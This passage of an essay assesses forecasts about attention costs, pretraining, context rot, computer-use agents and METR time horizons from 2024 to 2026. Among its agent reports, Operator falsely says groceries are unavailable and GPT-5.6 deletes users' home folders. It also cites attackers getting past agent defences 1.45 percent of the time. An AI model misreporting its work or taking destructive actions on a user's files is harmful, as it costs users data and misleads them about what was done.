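| 10,000 | 50 million | 460 billion |
| 1 billion | 5 × 10^17 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

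Ten times as many tokens need about a hundred times as many comparisons. For ordinary documents this matters less than the table suggests, because attention is only part of the computation. One comparison in GPT-3 takes roughly 500 multiplications and additions, while the rest of the network takes about 350 billion for each token, however long the text. Attention is only about 6 percent of the arithmetic at 10,000 tokens and passes half at around 150,000. Lee noticed that Google charged double per token for Gemini 1.5 Pro once the context exceeded 128,000 tokens. Gemini is a different model, but that is about the length at which one would expect attention to take up a large share of the computation.

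At a billion tokens, attention accounts for nearly all the computation. Processing a text of that length once with GPT-3 would take about seven times the computing power OpenAI used to train the model.

Lee wanted contexts that long because people read and hear hundreds of millions of words over their working lives. A lawyer might want a summary of hundreds of thousands of emails that are not among the trillions of tokens of public text a model was trained on. The usual workaround was to search for relevant documents and put only those in the context. If the search picked the wrong ones, the model gave a wrong answer.

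Engineers had already made attention much faster. A graphics chip (GPU) often spends more time moving numbers between its large, slow memory and its small, fast memory than calculating with them. FlashAttention, which the computer scientist Tri Dao developed with colleagues, reorganizes the calculation to move less data. Ring attention divides a long text among many chips and passes data from chip to chip in a ring until they have made all the necessary comparisons between tokens. Lee compared it to a dance class in which the men move on to a new partner after each dance. Both techniques make longer contexts practical, but neither reduces the number of comparisons.

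Mamba, which Dao and Albert Gu introduced in December 2023, is a kind of recurrent neural network, the design that transformers replaced, and does not use attention. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and stores what it remembers in a memory of fixed size, so the millionth token takes no more computation than the first. Older versions had to finish each word before starting the next, which made poor use of GPUs' ability to do thousands of things at once. Dao and Gu wanted to fix that while keeping the fixed-size memory. Such a memory cannot hold everything, however, and when Dao, Gu and researchers at Nvidia tested a Mamba model with 8 billion parameters, it matched transformers on a number of tasks but was worse at recalling information from its context.

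Their best results came from a hybrid with 24 Mamba layers and four attention layers. The Israeli startup AI21 built a much larger hybrid, Jamba 1.5 Large, with seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. AI21 estimated that Jamba needed 9 gigabytes of memory to keep track of 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 gigabytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Jamba scored 80 on the MMLU exam and Llama scored 86, though Lee cautioned that Meta's heavier spending on training might explain the gap. Google's Infini-attention, another compromise, used attention for recent tokens and compressed older ones, losing more detail as the text grew.

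Hybrids save a great deal of memory, but the number of comparisons they make still grows with the square of the text's length. If only one layer in eight uses attention, the model makes an eighth as many comparisons, so the same number of comparisons covers a text only about 2.8 times as long. Going from Gemini's 2 million tokens to a billion would take 250,000 times as many comparisons. Lee did not know which design would win, and he admitted that he had not worked out how Mamba's second version functioned. But he was "pretty confident" that scaling up transformers would not be enough on its own for models that handle billions of tokens. The arithmetic supports him if the model has to compare every token with every other, but it doesn't show whether a model could do the lawyer's job by searching the emails and taking notes.

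### What GPT-4.5 showed about pretraining

OpenAI released Orion on February 27, 2025, as GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had intended it to be GPT-5, but that it never improved enough across the board. Lee (2025) wrote in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that* that the model demonstrated "the power and limits of pretrained models".

GPT-4.5, the model known as Orion, cost $150 per million output tokens, twice as much as Claude 3.0 Opus. In December, Lee had taken the fact that OpenAI had not released Orion at a high price as a sign that the model was unimpressive. He was right about the model, but within three months OpenAI was charging a very high price for it. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* judged that it was not worth the extra money, though it noted that GPT-4 had cost about as much at launch. The shortage of chips was also real, as OpenAI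 warned developers that it might withdraw GPT-4.5 because the model used so much computing power.

The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) help separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both conventional LLMs and differ mainly in that GPT-4.5 had far more pretraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a small model, to reason.

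| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

More pretraining helped on every test, including math. Reinforcement learning helped far more in math, but it did not give o3-mini the facts that a large model learns in pretraining. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining, since OpenAI had also improved other parts of GPT-4.5's training.

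OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said GPT-4.5 "does hit the benchmarks that we expect", according to *Is AI progress slowing down?* in the AI newsletter Transformer. That conflicts with Bloomberg's report that the model, code-named Orion, had improved less than OpenAI's engineers expected. If Chen is right, the scaling law still held, but the model was a disappointment because rivals had found cheaper ways to improve. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, concluded that pretraining was not the best use of computing power in 2025.

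### GPT-5 and the return of large training runs

GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits McGrew's view. Epoch AI estimates that it took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. Until late 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times more on pretraining than on all later training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a lab cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance, so $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match the results of $200 million and $2 million. These figures are rough, and the saving varies by test.

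OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show accuracy on AIME problems rising from about 26 to 88 percent as the amount of reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. That growth was affordable only because it started from such a small base, and it could not continue as cheaply. If this later training starts at a hundredth of the cost of pretraining, two tenfold increases make the costs equal, and any further increase adds heavily to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more computing power than GPT-4.5.

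A shortage of chips had also held pretraining back. You estimated that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. The labs mostly did not build much larger models in 2025, so the year was a poor test of what such models can do. xAI was an exception. It pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise found that several runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not brought very large improvements.

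Opinion in the industry began to shift in late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI, and Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google’s Pretraining Prowess*, credited Google's strength in pretraining. Sutskever remained doubtful. He told Dwarkesh Patel that November that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its first model since GPT-4.5 with a completely retrained base, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. Asked that June whether pretraining was dead, Chen told the podcast Latent.Space that OpenAI had "always found some kind of technique" to get past its limits.

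Claude Mythos Preview is the most striking evidence that larger models are worth building again. Its price suggests that it is much bigger than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic may also be charging more because it has no close rival. Anthropic also trained the model extensively after pretraining, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining itself.

Lee's forecast therefore held up for the year after he made it, but it is doubtful as a claim about transformers in general. The same is true of the first half of his 2023 guess. By 2025 labs were getting more for their money from reinforcement learning than from extra pretraining. But people inside OpenAI have given conflicting accounts of whether GPT-4.5 fell short of expectations. Labs also appear to have gone back to large runs once they had more chips and reinforcement learning had become expensive.

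Lee also guessed that further progress might take "significant changes" in how models reason and handle long inputs. He was right about reasoning if a new training method counts as such a change, but wrong if he meant a new architecture, since o1's successors improved without one. Amodei wrote in January 2025, after reasoning models had arrived, that all current models still used the basic transformer. The case for a new architecture is stronger for long inputs, because training a model differently does not reduce the number of token pairs it has to compare.

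## Agents and long tasks, 2025 to 2026

An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. In November 2025, Lee argued that his doubts about long inputs apply even more to agents than to chatbots, because every page an agent opens and every step it takes adds tokens to its context. He had spent part of that summer trying to get agents to do his shopping.

### Sixteen groceries

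Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, is a computer-use agent that operates a browser by clicking, scrolling and typing. In the launch video, an OpenAI employee gave it a handwritten list of five groceries. In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) gave it a list of 16 items, marked on the template he uses for his own shopping. Operator listed several unmarked items, read "(5)" after bananas as 15, and left out Cheerios. After Lee corrected the list, it put 13 of the 16 items in his online cart but missed the pineapple, onions and pasta sauce. On a second attempt, it lost its login partway through and then wrongly reported that some items were not available for delivery. Operator took more than 30 minutes and needed several interventions to fill the cart, which Lee did by hand in less than four minutes. Agents from Anthropic and the Chinese startup Manus did worse.

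In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which combined Operator with Deep Research, a tool for reading long material on the web. Lee had reviewed Deep Research favorably in February. Lee (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Agent* that the new agent read 15 of the 16 grocery items correctly, missing only the onions. It worked for six minutes and then gave up because a safety monitor had blocked the login page for the grocery chain Harris Teeter. Kroger owns the chain and hosts its login form, and the monitor blocked the page because Lee had never mentioned Kroger. After Lee asked the agent to let him log in, it eventually put all 15 items in the cart.

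In these reviews, Lee argued that the agents were too unreliable to trust, though he expected the companies to fix this, within months in the case of groceries. He thought people would gain little even from an agent that worked perfectly, because they would have to write down preferences such as which peanut butter they like and whether to buy the generic brand to save a dollar. Most people, he thought, would find it easier to pick the items themselves. He also expected grocery sites to add AI features of their own.

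The scores are evidence about only the first claim, and weak evidence, since Lee used one list and ran it only a few times. For the second claim, the important figure is the four minutes, the most time an agent could have saved him.

### Marcus's reasons

Lee expected computer-use agents to become reliable but thought few people would want them. Marcus thought everyone would want reliable agents, but that LLMs could not supply them. Marcus (2025) wrote in January that agents would eventually be worth trillions of dollars and do a huge share of knowledge work, but "probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases".

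In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) extended his old objection about understanding to agents, saying they have no concept of what it means to delete a database, for example. He also expected mistakes to build up over many steps, as Lee had said of long chains of thought. In a test by the company Penrose, models tracked account balances through a year of real data, and their errors tended to compound. Marcus also thought that shallow understanding left agents open to attack, and cited a large trial in which attackers got past even the most secure system 1.45 percent of the time.

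The argument about compounding errors is weaker than it looks because, as noted in the discussion of o1, a system that notices its mistakes can correct them. A coding agent can run its program and see whether it works, but an agent that books the wrong flight may get no sign of its mistake. The security argument is stronger because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1.45 percent chance of success, 48 attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of getting in.

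Marcus was largely right about 2025. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, described ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for the year as correct and noted that agents had not proved reliable.

### Context rot

By November Lee was less concerned with clicking than with the length of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported in March 2025 that the length of software task leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months. It measures length by the time the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each model on every task six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly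 this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people five hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

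Lee (2025), in *Context rot*, agreed that the trend had "some room to run" but suspected that "relatively soon" it would meet "fundamental limitations of the attention mechanism". Part of his case was the growing amount of computation that attention requires, which he had explained a year earlier. He now added that models made poor use of the long contexts they already had. Willison (2025) traced the term "context rot" to a commenter on Hacker News, who noticed Gemini 2.5 getting worse at around 100,000 tokens, particularly when the context was full of distractions and dead ends. Lee compared this to trying to write an article while thinking about what he ate for breakfast in 2019 and thousands of other things.

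His best evidence came from Adobe. In older tests, researchers hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a long document and then asked what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. By March 2024 models were good at this, but the question and the hidden sentence share most of their words. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues removed nearly all of that overlap. The hidden sentence might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question which character has been to Dresden. A model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, and in a short prompt the leading models usually made the connection. Lee gave these figures:

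| Model | Short prompt | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | 22% |

Accuracy fell further when the question was who had been to Saxony, which takes one more step to answer. Lee reasoned that a job lasting days or weeks would be far more complex than answering such a question and would need far more tokens.

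The test clearly shows that these models got worse well before their context windows were full, but it is weaker evidence of how long a task models can do. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, and METR's horizons had grown quickly since then, so context rot had not stopped the trend so far. METR also does not count a search through millions of words as a long task, because many workers could split it up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. That work requires memory, though a page of notes might be enough.

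Researchers have also reached different conclusions about the cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) concludes that length itself hurts performance, even when the model has found everything it needs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes the difficulty mainly to finding the right passage. It extends the Adobe test to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentences they relied on. If retrieval is the problem, a good search tool could solve much of it without any change to attention.

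### Forecasts for 2026

At the end of 2025, Lee, his colleague Kai Williams and eight guests published Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*. The table lists the predictions most relevant to what models can do alongside those of Marcus, who gave no probabilities.

| Forecast | Author | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Context windows of leading models stay around a million tokens | Williams | 80% |
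| Models complete 20-hour software tasks half the time | Williams | 55% |
| An established lab releases a text diffusion model for mainstream use | Williams | 75% |
| US GDP grows less than 3.5% in the year to the third quarter | Lee | 90% |
| No artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027 | Marcus | – |
| Humanoid household robots remain "all demo and very little product" | Marcus | – |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI increases | Marcus | – |

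A text diffusion model starts from noise and refines many tokens at once, while an ordinary LLM generates one token at a time. Lee meant his GDP forecast to test whether a sudden AI takeoff was near. The forecast would come true if agents improved slowly or if businesses were just slow to adopt them, so it is weak evidence about the models themselves.

Williams observed that context windows had stopped growing after 2024 and that Google had cut its largest from two million tokens to one. He cited Lee's article to explain why. But he thought it slightly more likely than not that the length of tasks models could do would quadruple. Both forecasts could come true only if models could do much longer tasks without much longer contexts, which Lee had doubted.

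Marcus's list has nothing as specific about agents. He forecast that people would look back on 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, though he said valuations might rise before they fell. Anthropic has since had an IPO that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls a blockbuster.

### How far the trend went

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at nearly five hours. That figure would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, as in the older trend, and about 30 hours if it doubled every five months, the faster pace Williams saw in 2025. His 20-hour forecast was therefore only slightly above the older trend.

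*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after its predecessor. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the figure would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March that guess seemed to her much too conservative. Understanding AI urged caution, noting that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours and quoting METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

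The range was so wide because the model could solve some of METR's hardest problems. According to METR (2026), the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours. It then added much longer tasks. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that progress was still exponential on tasks that software can check.

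The choice of curve adds uncertainty. In the formula above, the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is h × 4^(−1/b). If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the best fit has a smaller b, which tends to raise the 50 percent horizon and lower the 80 percent one. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent ones by up to 100 percent. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

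The trend is more certain than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Lee's suspicion was about the trend, which showed no sign of slowing a year later on tasks like METR's.

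Programmers noticed the change too. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had complained in 2025 that the industry was overpredicting and had spoken of a "Decade of the Agent". Willison (2026) quoted his view in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", which puts the turning point a few weeks after Lee's article. In July, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described how Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A port is an unusually favorable case because the old program shows what the new one should do. Even so, this one would have taken a person far more than 20 hours. Together with METR's results, it makes it very likely that Williams's forecast came true.

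### Working around attention

His forecast about context windows also appears to have held, since they did not grow much even as tasks became much longer. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, has a window of a million tokens.

One reason is a technique called compaction. In *Claude Code and What Comes Next*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops when its context fills up, takes notes on its progress, clears the context and resumes from the notes. The Hacker News commenter who coined "context rot" was already doing this by hand in June 2025. Maio writes in *Context is the Only Lever* that Anthropic has since built compaction into the interface it sells to developers.

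Compaction also addresses Lee's worry about the amount of computation long contexts require. For a job of 10 million tokens, a model working in a single context would have to compare about 5 × 10^13 pairs of tokens. Fifty sessions of 200,000 tokens each need only about 10^12 comparisons, a fiftieth as many, excluding those for the notes. Doubling the job's length doubles the comparisons with compaction but quadruples them in a single context. However, the model loses any information left out of its notes unless it can look it up again.

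Coding agents can easily look things up because the program they are working on is stored in files they can search. Lee had compared attention to a database without an index, which a computer must scan from beginning to end. Files and search tools give the agent something like an index outside the model.

Dividing the work among several agents has a similar effect, since each agent needs only its own part in context. Willison gave the same video game prompt to Claude Fable 5 and to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode that relies heavily on sub-agents, and Sol Ultra produced a much better game. Because the comparison used two different models and only one game, it can't show how much the sub-agents helped.

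Better models matter as well. Karpathy credited their "long-term coherence and tenacity", and Mollick credited both the model and the tools around it. METR's chart cannot separate the effects of the two, because METR picks a suitable set of tools for each model and measures the combination. Separating them would require running the same model on the same long tasks with and without notes, search and helpers.

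Lee had anticipated the workarounds. He wrote that such techniques were "fine as far as they go" but suspected that they "can only mitigate the underlying problem". That may be true of attention, and the stalled growth of context windows suggests that the limit he identified is real. He was wrong to expect it to restrict the length of tasks so soon, though "relatively soon" is vague enough that he could still argue that not enough time has passed.

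### Work that is hard to check

METR's tasks are more clearly specified than most jobs, and software can score the results. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task obviously needs an enormous context, but both require judgment, and software can't check the answers. The results therefore fit what Lee wrote about reinforcement learning in 2024 better than they fit his argument about attention.

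Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Naam criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's measurements, and METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. But the slower growth is a reason not to read the chart as a forecast for whole jobs. Context rot, poor judgment or missing background knowledge could explain that slower growth, and the comparison does not distinguish among them.

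Marcus's complaint about reliability also still has some merit. In July 2026 Willison quoted an OpenAI developer's explanation of a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often the user had given it full access without the usual protections. The model tried to make the computer's name for the user's home folder point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Marcus had described a similar blunder a year earlier. These few cases are a good reason not to give a coding agent unrestricted access to a computer, though they do not make such agents useless.

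Lee's stronger claim was that LLMs could not be the basis for useful agents this decade outside narrow uses. That claim now depends on counting software as a narrow use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do and left Claude most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. Although it was far from replacing an employee, it did a lot of useful work.

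The same division suggests why Lee's second claim about shopping agents could still hold despite the success of coding agents, though figures on how many people use computer-use agents are hard to find. In software, a short decision about what to build can lead to days of execution, which an agent can take over. With groceries, deciding what to buy is most of the job, and the rest took Lee less than four minutes.
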